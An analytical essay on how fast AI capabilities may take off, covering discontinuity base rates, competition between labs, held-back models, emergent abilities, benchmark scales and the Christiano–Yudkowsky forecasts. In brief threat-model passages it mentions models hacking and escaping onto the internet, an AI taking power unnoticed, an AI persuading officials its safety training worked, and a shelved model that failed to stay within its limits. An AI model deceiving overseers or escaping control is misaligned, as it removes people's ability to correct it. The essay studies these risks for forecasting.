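AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a jump around AGI convincing, though it considers the question open. One is that developers could quickly make a huge number of copies of the first AGI. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but it usually replaces one that is only slightly worse.

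Another argument for sudden jumps is that machines' skills are uneven. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough to use, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when they are introduced. AI Impacts replies that people can often use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do with navigation software. It admits that this doesn't always work, since a human driver can't use a computer's reaction speed.

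AI Impacts weighed these arguments against what it called an extremely low base rate of such jumps. At the time, it had verified only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Grace later concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought.

Sudden increases in spending are a further complication. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives. After GPT-3 appeared, one participant in the takeoff debate considered a secret American AI project of the same relative size, which would cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. But the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing slightly more than tenfold a year, so the project would be less than four years ahead of the trend. At the more recent rate of 4.1-fold a year,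 it would be about six and a half years ahead.

Neither figure would count as a discontinuity. But in a field that moves this fast, a jump too small for AI Impacts to record could still give one project an enormous advantage.

For the same reason, the number of jumps per year may be a poor guide to AI. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. If AI makes centuries' worth of ordinary technological progress in two decades, this share may be more informative than the 2% chance based on jumps per year. Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had sharp changes in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

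## How far competition keeps AI developers close together

A developer two years ahead of everyone else could have an enormous advantage, even though AI Impacts wouldn't count its advance as a discontinuity. Christiano's argument implies that such leads should be rare, because the leading projects have already taken the easy gains. Several companies now spend heavily on much the same technology, so we can check how close together they stay.

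### How long anyone stays in front

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for nearly as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the lead had changed hands 17 times by mid-2026. Models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

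Those seven weeks are for a single model, and a company stays in front for longer if the next model to take the lead is also its own. Epoch AI lists the record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first is OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, followed by OpenAI's o1 in December and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. OpenAI therefore led for about six and a half months, including a little over three with o1.

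The margins are also small. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and o1 scored 142.7, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, so seven weeks of progress adds only about 2 points. Some of the 17 changes may therefore be due to measurement error. The case that the leaders are close still holds, because small errors couldn't reverse the order of two models that were far apart.

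Other developers are further behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

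A four-month lag means that today's best open model is about as good as the best closed model of four months ago. Matching today's closed models could take open developers longer than that. The average gap is 8 points, and an open developer improving by 14 points a year would need nearly seven months to gain that much. The longer figure is more useful to anyone worried about what a leader could do before others catch up.

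Heavy spending helps to explain why no AI developer stays far ahead for long. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are expected to make $725 billion of capital investments in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, though not all of it is for AI (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that it is hard to pull ahead once companies are investing hundreds of billions, though it could still happen. Yudkowsky pointed to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as a counterexample, because it had an advantage over rivals that were also investing billions.

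### Models that developers keep back

These comparisons cover released models, but developers also have unreleased ones. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, many with proofs that a computer can check (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). A few days earlier, OpenAI had reportedly shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. That model had reportedly failed to stay reliably within the limits set for it (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

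A model can also affect the world before the public can use it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. According to Epoch AI, selected partners had already been using it to find and fix bugs. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities at scale. The partners had some warning of this rise, which looked sudden to most people.

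A jump at the public frontier can result from a company's decision about when to release a model. Suppose a company improves its best model by 14 points a year. If it releases a new version every month, outsiders see steps of a little over 1 point. If it waits a year, they see all 14 points at once, although its research went no faster.

The public frontier makes a large jump only if no other company releases a comparable model first. In a close race, rivals' releases would fill most of the gap. A large public jump would therefore suggest either that several companies had been holding back or that one was far ahead.

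Christiano expected coding tools to become more useful fairly smoothly, with the size of each step depending on "arbitrary decisions about when to release something". In the comments on a later conversation with Yudkowsky, he told a reader that when a technology seems to appear suddenly, the main reason is usually a big private project. Its members might put in 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, so progress that looks sudden to outsiders is steady to them. He thought in 2021 that this was becoming rarer, but OpenAI's mathematics model suggests that it still happens.

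Much of the value of a gradual takeoff comes from the warning it gives. If progress is gradual only inside AI companies, only those companies get the warning.

The public record also can't show how close together the unreleased models are. If every company holds its models back for about three months, the gaps between released models will roughly match the gaps between unreleased ones. If only the leader waits, its real lead is three months longer than it appears.

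### Whether rivals overlook the same things

Even a close race doesn't guarantee gradual progress, because all the developers can speed up or advance suddenly together, for example when an old idea starts working at a larger scale. *Takes on takeoff* warns that the new systems might behave so differently that safety methods developed for the old ones stop working.

Reasoning models are a milder example. OpenAI released the first two in September 2024, and competition closed its lead in about half a year, with Google having the top-scoring model by the end of March 2025. Meanwhile, the frontier began rising by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. For people outside the industry, the change in speed probably mattered more than which company was ahead.

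Companies that copy one another may also neglect the same things. Yudkowsky illustrated this by imagining an investor who wants faster cheetahs and can copy whatever works in other species. The investor would envy falcons and ignore our slow ancestors. Intelligence didn't help humans outrun a cheetah until they had enough of it to build vehicles, and by then they had practically won the contest between species. If general intelligence is unprofitable until very late, competitors who copy whatever makes money now could all neglect it.

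Christiano replied that AI can be valuable long before it makes a good robot, because it could help people design better robots or better AI. He expects this to attract huge investment years before any system could take over the world. The cheetah investors in Yudkowsky's story could not have hired early humans to breed better cheetahs. So the story works only if weak general intelligence is nearly useless for research and design as well as for running. Coding tools are already a counterexample, at least for the kind of AI companies are building now.

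In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed a real case of possible neglect. EfficientZero, a small research team's program, had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. DeepMind had trained a version of its program MuZero on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky at first thought the result might falsify Christiano's view, because it seemed to be a huge jump in an area where DeepMind had made a serious effort.

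The jump turned out to be much smaller. DeepMind's version, which needed less play because it replayed past frames, had reached higher scores with its 200 million frames, so the two figures weren't comparable. The writer Gwern estimated that DeepMind's version would have needed only about four times as much play as EfficientZero to match its scores. Christiano guessed that efficiency had improved fourfold two years earlier and twofold the year after that, so another fourfold gain was not extraordinary. DeepMind also published similar results almost immediately. Yudkowsky conceded the point but noted that the fourfold figure was only an estimate.

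This episode supports Christiano's claim that small teams rarely leave the big laboratories behind, but it also shows how a laboratory can neglect an easy improvement. According to a friend of one participant, DeepMind had tried the idea before it began to focus on learning from little data. The idea didn't help with what DeepMind wanted at the time, so DeepMind apparently ignored it for a while.

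Neglecting an ability that drives takeoff might do harm, although neglecting Atari games did not. Christiano agreed that his view depends on developers not neglecting such an ability. He expects whatever leads to transformative AI to be mainstream, with more work going into it than went into language models in 2021.

### What a short lead is worth

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources big enough for its holder to dominate the world. Many people thought only a sudden takeoff could give one project such a lead. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued by analogy with history that a gradual takeoff could too.

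He pictured a gradual takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Suppose a 30-year lead in industrial technology was enough for one country to overpower another. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be enough, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of less than four months would be. By that standard, even the seven-month gap between American and Chinese models could become decisive if it lasted until progress was much faster.

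If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is

advantage = 2^(length of lead ÷ doubling time)

The middle column below shows how large an advantage a three-month lead gives at different speeds. The last column shows how long a lead must be to give a 1.19-fold advantage.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead | Lead that gives a 1.19-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
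| 12 months | 1.19 times | 3 months |
| 6 months | 1.41 times | 6½ weeks |
| 3 months | 2 times | 3 weeks |
| 1 month | 8 times | 1 week |

Christiano guessed in 2021 that a year of progress in AI software was worth about as much as doubling the hardware. If so, a follower three months behind could catch up today by using 19% more chips. If a month of software progress were worth a doubling of hardware, the follower would need eight times as many chips and might not be able to buy them in time.

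Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he says he realised within a few months that one of his key arguments was importantly flawed. He still thinks such an advantage is possible, but now thinks there is a strong tendency against it when many projects share in the takeoff, as they probably would in a gradual one.

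The table shows why sharing matters so much. The eightfold advantage assumes that the lead is still three months long after progress has sped up. If followers speed up as much as the leader does, they take less time to reach the leader's current level. A leader that starts out 1.19 times as capable as its followers keeps that advantage, but its lead shrinks from three months to about a week.

To keep a three-month lead, the leader would have to go from a quarter of a doubling ahead to three doublings ahead, a 12-fold increase. This could happen if only the leader had AI that greatly accelerated research, and kept it secret. It could also happen if copying a rival always took three months, perhaps because followers had to wait for a release or build a new data centre. But if leaks sped up along with research, the lead would shrink.

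The seven-week median stay at the top is only mildly reassuring. A lead of that length now gives a company very little power over its rivals, but it could matter a great deal if research became much faster and companies stopped releasing their best models.

### How the forecasts made in 2021 turned out

Christiano repeatedly pressed Yudkowsky for predictions that would be testable before the end of the world. They found few on which they clearly disagreed, but their conversations include several forecasts relevant to competition.

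Christiano expected Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, to have modest value at first. He suggested that its value might climb quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year and then double annually. If it had reached $10 million in 2022, coding tools of this kind would at that rate be worth $160 million a year in 2026. Reuters (2026) reports Anthropic's total annualised revenue in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. For the forecast to hold, coding tools would have to bring in less than about a quarter of 1% of that revenue, which is very hard to believe.

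Christiano was therefore right that coding tools would become steadily more important, but he greatly underestimated how fast. His error doesn't show that there was a jump, because revenue can grow tenfold a year smoothly. Yudkowsky suggested counting smooth exponential growth in income as a win for Christiano and jumpier growth as a win for himself, but they never agreed on how to measure it. He also warned that income could be a poor guide to value, since competition might drive down prices even as the tools improved.

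Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. This makes it hard to give him much credit for predicting the outcome.

Christiano did better on total spending. In 2021 he estimated that about $10 billion a year was spent on AI research and development, and he expected this to reach trillions before AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Four companies' capital spending of $725 billion isn't the same as research spending, but it is closer to what Christiano expected. That spending rose 77% in a year, far less than the tenfold leap that Christiano said would undermine his argument.

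High spending doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's view, since very little of it may be going to the approach that turns out to matter. He compared this with aviation, where nobody could have predicted from the amount spent on improving travel what the Wright brothers were about to do.

Christiano predicted that competition would erode Nvidia's markup on the chips that most AI developers use. He thought the markup was about tenfold and that Nvidia could charge it because it was ahead of its rivals. His forecast has gone badly so far. Yudkowsky remarked that such a markup was already odd in the competitive world Christiano described. Christiano replied that Nvidia's lead hadn't been worth much in the past, because it hadn't sold many of these chips.

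Nvidia's lead has since become very valuable. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, 2026) reports that $89 billion of one quarter's revenue came from data centres. Revenue can rise in a boom even as the profit on each chip falls, so this figure doesn't measure Nvidia's markup. But rivals have had an enormous incentive to catch up for five years, and they haven't displaced Nvidia. Competition can apparently leave one company well ahead in an essential part of the industry, even while the companies that buy from it stay close together.

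Christiano and Yudkowsky also set odds on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. Under the terms Christiano gave in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI had to be built before the contest and be able to win gold within its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. It was unclear to some whether an AI built later in 2025 would count. On the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano asked to keep to the stricter version, which excluded such an AI.

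Google and OpenAI both reached gold in July 2025, and the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour with Christiano's agreement. If we take Christiano's probability as exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%, Yudkowsky had considered the outcome twice as likely. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now, on this evidence alone, give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained much less, because he had given that outcome 92%, only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

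Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. It would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on the slow, smooth effects of making models larger. But he also said the result would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields, because few people had worked on getting machines to prove theorems, there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and the work had little economic value.

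Christiano also believed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance of gold higher than 16%, though he guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him. If he was right about the deep learning researchers, Yudkowsky's win gives little support to his particular view of intelligence. Two rival companies reached gold at the same Olympiad, which fits Christiano's expectation that developers stay close together.

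Yudkowsky pointed out that forecasts like these are hard to score because most weeks are uneventful even if progress is jerky. Christiano should therefore gain a little credit most of the time and occasionally lose a lot. Suppose the chance of a major surprise each year is 10% on one view and 30% on another. A year without a surprise favours the first view by a factor of about 1.3 (90 ÷ 70), but a single surprise favours the second by a factor of 3, which cancels out more than four quiet years.

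### Where one field ends and another begins

The claim that crowded fields progress smoothly depends on what counts as a field. A reader of the conversation between Christiano and Yudkowsky raised this objection with the example of start-ups, which sometimes beat large companies despite having far fewer people and much less money. One could explain each success by saying that the start-up was the only company working on its problem, but software as a whole was crowded. Similarly, few people were building aeroplanes in 1903, but many more were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships.

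After a sudden takeoff, someone could still defend Christiano's view by saying that a small group developed the decisive method and few people had been working on it. If the field can always be defined narrowly enough to count as uncrowded, no jump could be evidence against his view.

Another commenter replied that the count has to include start-ups that fail. If start-ups as a group earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, large companies would clearly be missing something, but a return of 10% would look like an ordinary reward for taking risks. The first commenter answered that the average return doesn't show whether one of the successes might be a jump, and that many people had probably failed to build aeroplanes before the Wright brothers succeeded.

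Christiano answered that start-ups making rapid, unpredictable technical progress account for a very small share of all progress. He added that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field, people may ignore it until it wins, but in a big one they generally notice and invest well before then. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. One can then track the smooth improvement of both technologies and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

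The commenter mostly accepted this, but expected new ideas to cause kinks, where the rate of progress changes. The index has risen faster since reasoning models appeared, which looks more like a kink than a jump. Following existing curves can fail even without a jump. In early 2024, for example, forecasters had no curve for reasoning models.

Christiano also gave rough numbers, which made his claim harder to adjust afterwards. He said that language modelling in 2021 was three or four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor industry, and that learning Atari games from little data was far less competitive still. He expected anything close to transformative AI to have much more work behind it than either field had then. He said that a major AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area would seriously challenge his view.

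This is a real test if someone counts the people and money behind each approach before it succeeds, but it is much harder to apply to approaches that companies keep secret.

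## Whether smooth scores mean smooth capabilities

Christiano's argument predicts smooth progress in whatever developers are trying to improve. What the training of a language model improves most directly is its loss. The model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average, over many tokens, of

−log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

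so loss falls as predictions get better. It has fallen more smoothly than almost anything else in AI. But nobody pays for a low loss or fears one, so its smoothness matters only if useful and dangerous abilities improve smoothly along with it.

### GPT-3 and its loss

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that loss follows a power law, falling by about the same percentage each time the computing power used in training is multiplied by a given factor. OpenAI extended this trend to 100 times more computing power and saw at most a slight departure from it.

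Even an improvement in loss can look larger or smaller depending on the scale. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of test sentences, GPT-3 lowered the record perplexity from 35.8 to 20.5. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, and a perplexity of 20.5 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20.5 equally likely words. Perplexity fell by 43%, while loss fell by 16%, from 3.58 to 3.02.

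As GPT-3 was scaled up, abilities such as translating and answering trivia questions improved smoothly, but arithmetic improved much more abruptly. The second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time and every other kind of arithmetic less than 10% of the time. The full GPT-3, with 175 billion, got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones. It had probably not memorised the answers, since OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17.

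In late 2021, readers of the conversations between Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether anyone could have predicted GPT-3. One of them plotted past results on Penn Treebank and estimated that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern replied that the trend was precise but couldn't be used to predict what matters, such as how low loss must go before a model can hack computers and escape onto the internet, which ability will appear next, or how much money a further small drop in loss would earn. He suspects that the curve is smooth because it averages over hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which improves suddenly.

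Yudkowsky took Gwern's side. He said that someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could use the smooth trend to predict when each ability would arrive, but we have only our own planet to observe. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in revenue, jobs or any benchmark people already used, but was sceptical of jumps in something nobody could propose a way to measure. The reader who had plotted the trend also found it suspicious that the smooth quantities were easy to measure while the jumpy ones were not.

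Gwern seems right that the trend didn't show which abilities larger models would have. He asked for a forecast made in 2018 of what GPT-3 turned out to do, and nobody could produce one. Such forecasts would have been very valuable, so their absence suggests they were too hard to make. But at a time when many people expected progress to stall, the trend did predict that a much larger model would be much better at predicting text, and OpenAI bet a lot of money on that prediction.

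### Emergent abilities and how to score them

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent, as with GPT-3's arithmetic, if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On MMLU, a set of 57 tests in subjects such as history and law, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than chance, but models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even GPT-3 did no better than chance. OpenAI suggested that GPT-3's design might be wrong for the task, but Google's PaLM later succeeded with much the same design and about eight times as much computing power.

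*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first.

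Earlier researchers had marked GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems as right or wrong, and scores jumped as models got larger. Schaeffer and colleagues counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead, and the scores improved steadily. They also added more test questions, which showed that even the smaller models did better than chance. With a harsh enough scoring rule, they made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly too.

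They don't claim that every emergent ability is an illusion. Wei and colleagues had noticed that loss on six emergent tasks improved while scores were still close to chance, but this didn't help them predict when scores would rise. A later review, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), quotes a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a threshold, even under scoring rules that give partial credit.

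### Fifty steps in a row

Exact scoring produces jumps because errors compound. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

chance of completing n steps without an error = pⁿ

| Accuracy per step | Average errors in 50 steps | Success on a 50-step task | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 14 |
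| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | 693 |

All four columns show the same improvement. From top to bottom, accuracy per step rises by only about ten percentage points, while the whole task goes from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding.

Which column matters for takeoff depends on whether a person checks the AI's work. If someone does, the number of errors matters most. It falls steadily from 5 to 0.05, so the person has less and less to correct and the AI becomes gradually more useful. If the AI works alone and one mistake ruins everything, success on the whole task matters most. This could be true of an AI that runs a long experiment unsupervised, or one that is trying to take power without anyone noticing. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but some real tasks also fail entirely because of one mistake.

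Although each task goes abruptly from impossible to easy, the total amount of work AI can do alone may rise smoothly, because tasks vary in length. As errors become rarer, AI will master tasks of 10 steps, then 100, then 1,000. But the total would jump if most of the valuable work consisted of tasks of about the same length. For instance, AI might do little for research until it can finish whole projects. Christiano would reply that doing parts of a project already speeds up research.

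The jump also takes time. Suppose the number of steps a model can complete with 50% success doubles every four months. Its success rate on the 50-step task would then take about nine months to rise from 8% to 61%, and a little over two years to rise from 0.5% to 95%. If the number of steps doubled every month, the same changes would take about ten weeks and under seven months.

The real curve may be less steep, because models can sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes. Large gaps in training compute between the models researchers compare can also make the curve look steeper. GPT-3 took about 13 times as much compute to train as the next smaller model. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the estimate Gundlach and colleagues cite, a 13-fold increase takes almost two years. A developer who had trained several models in between might have seen arithmetic improve in stages.

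### Forecasting abilities from loss

Since 2023, researchers have studied how well loss, or the computing power that lowers it, predicts performance on particular tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Small changes in method also affected the results. Performance on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's.

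Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple and skipped loss altogether, relating accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−log Q = A ÷ C^α

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. They fitted this to smaller models and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were wrong by two percentage points on average. The worst case was a set of school mathematics problems, where the error was 5.6 points.

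These results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to models that already scored at least five points above chance, because weaker results were too noisy. Their results therefore show that an ability often grows predictably once it has appeared, but are little help in predicting when a new one will appear. If computing power grows 4.1-fold a year, a 6.7-fold increase also takes only about 16 months. Longer forecasts have sometimes worked. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average result on a set of coding problems from models that used a thousandth of its computing power, though performance on individual problems didn't always rise with scale.

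More flexible methods make better predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that uses the changes in a model's accuracy so far to predict how it will continue to change. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. But the network needs some of a model's earlier results on a task to predict the later ones.

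If developers keep using the same training data, models with the same loss have similar abilities, whatever their size or design, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). A developer whose loss falls on schedule can therefore expect the abilities already seen at each level of loss. But abilities don't always change predictably, or even in a consistent direction, as loss falls, so somebody has to reach a given loss first to find out which abilities come with it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can perform quite differently.

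Compared with 2020, developers also do much more to a model after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that teaching a model to follow instructions and satisfy people's preferences can greatly change its performance without any change in the computing power used for pretraining. A smooth loss curve is therefore weaker evidence of smooth capabilities now than it was for GPT-3.

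### Six months on two scales

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the best AI scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Meanwhile, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about its usual pace. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra at 167, up from 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a longer-term trend of about 14.

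The way Epoch AI builds the index explains part of this difference. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI looks for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known results at once. A model doesn't need to have taken every test, and hard new benchmarks can take over from old ones that models have mastered. Only the differences between C and D affect the prediction, so the numbers themselves are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

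Under this formula, steady progress in ability gives an S-shaped curve on any one benchmark. If the best model's ability rises by 7 points every six months, its scores on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an s of 0.25 might be 3%, 15%, 50%, 85% and 97%. Someone who looked only at these scores would see progress speed up and then slow down, although ability rose at the same rate throughout.

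The results on ARC-AGI-3 can be read in the same way. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, between the two results above (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Progress was very fast, but these three results give no sign that it was speeding up if we treat the scores as chances of success and convert them to odds. The odds rose 86-fold in the first four months and 3.9-fold in the next six weeks, so they roughly tripled each month in both periods. Progress looks like it accelerated sharply only when measured in percentage points, because the best score rose by about 30 points in the first period and 32 in the much shorter second.

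A model's score can depend as much on how it is tested as on the model itself. Astra's 62.7% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. Measured in odds, switching harness raised the score more than six months of new models had.

One critic of graphs like these argues that most benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are. FrontierMath, for example, originally had 300 difficult mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more of them than the last, its score rises by 20 percentage points. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The designers' choice of problems stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so a jump,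 a plateau or a straight line may reflect that choice more than the models' progress.

Combining benchmarks doesn't entirely solve this. Designers tend to write tests that existing models can neither ace nor completely fail, so their choices may distort many tests in the same way. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend might therefore provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones. The index is good evidence that models are improving across many tests, but it can't show whether going from 150 to 164 will change the world more or less than going from 136 to 150 did. A steady rise of 14 points a year could still have sudden effects.

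### Time horizons

Hours of human work are a more natural unit. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later.

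Whether this was a jump depends on the trend used for comparison. In METR's figures of January 2026, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Extending the slowest trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about 3½ hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and extending the fastest gives about 15. The model was roughly a year ahead of the slowest trend and about a month behind the fastest. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the one-month shortfall may not mean much.

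METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that this horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. If every minute of a task carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake, as in the 50-step example, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. If all three horizons double every four months, choosing a stricter standard delays the milestone without changing the shape of the trend. Models would then reach any given length of task about six months later at 80% than at 50%, and about two years later at 99%.

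But the length of a time horizon doesn't measure how useful it is. Going from 8 hours to 16 counts as one doubling, just like going from 1 hour to 2, though it might matter far more if important research tasks take two working days.

METR also says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. It gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. If the next model could do a month of work, METR's chart might show little more than another result above 16 hours. The measure therefore becomes unreliable as AI approaches the projects lasting weeks or months that seem most relevant to takeoff.

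### World output

World output might seem a better measure, since money is a natural unit and Christiano chose it in advance for his doubling test. But the test can classify a takeoff as fast even if nothing jumps. In reply to a writer who made this objection, Christiano worked through a simple case in which AI can replace people perfectly:

total output = human output + AI output

Suppose AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output rises from about 1% of human output to 100%, which almost doubles the total, and ordinary growth makes up the rest. The takeoff barely counts as slow, because total output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

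Suppose AI output grows tenfold every year. Total output begins its first one-year doubling when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Over the previous four years, total output grew by little more than a quarter, even with ordinary growth of 3% a year. By Christiano's test this takeoff is fast, although AI output grew at a steady rate. He expects growth to be slower than this model implies, partly because people and AI will produce more together than separately. He has nevertheless raised his probability of a takeoff that is fast by this test to between 40% and 50%, with most of that in cases close to the boundary.

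Kokotajlo has a more fundamental objection. He thinks the most important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that it will probably come before growth in world output speeds up. Output grows faster only after AI has gained certain abilities and companies have put them to use, while losing control may require other abilities and take less time.

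He gives several ways this could happen. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Rival governments could keep their best systems secret and off the market. Building factories and overcoming established companies might take longer than seizing power, which took Hernán Cortés only about two years in Mexico. Instead of seizing power, an AI could just persuade officials that its safety training had worked, which many respected people would probably be saying anyway.

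Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but on the estimates he used, world output was still close to its ancient trend. It didn't grow much faster until around 1850.

Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700, particularly in the countries that mattered. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought, and that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output. Christiano's reply helps only if someone is watching the right countries, and even their output would not reveal an AI that its developer keeps secret.

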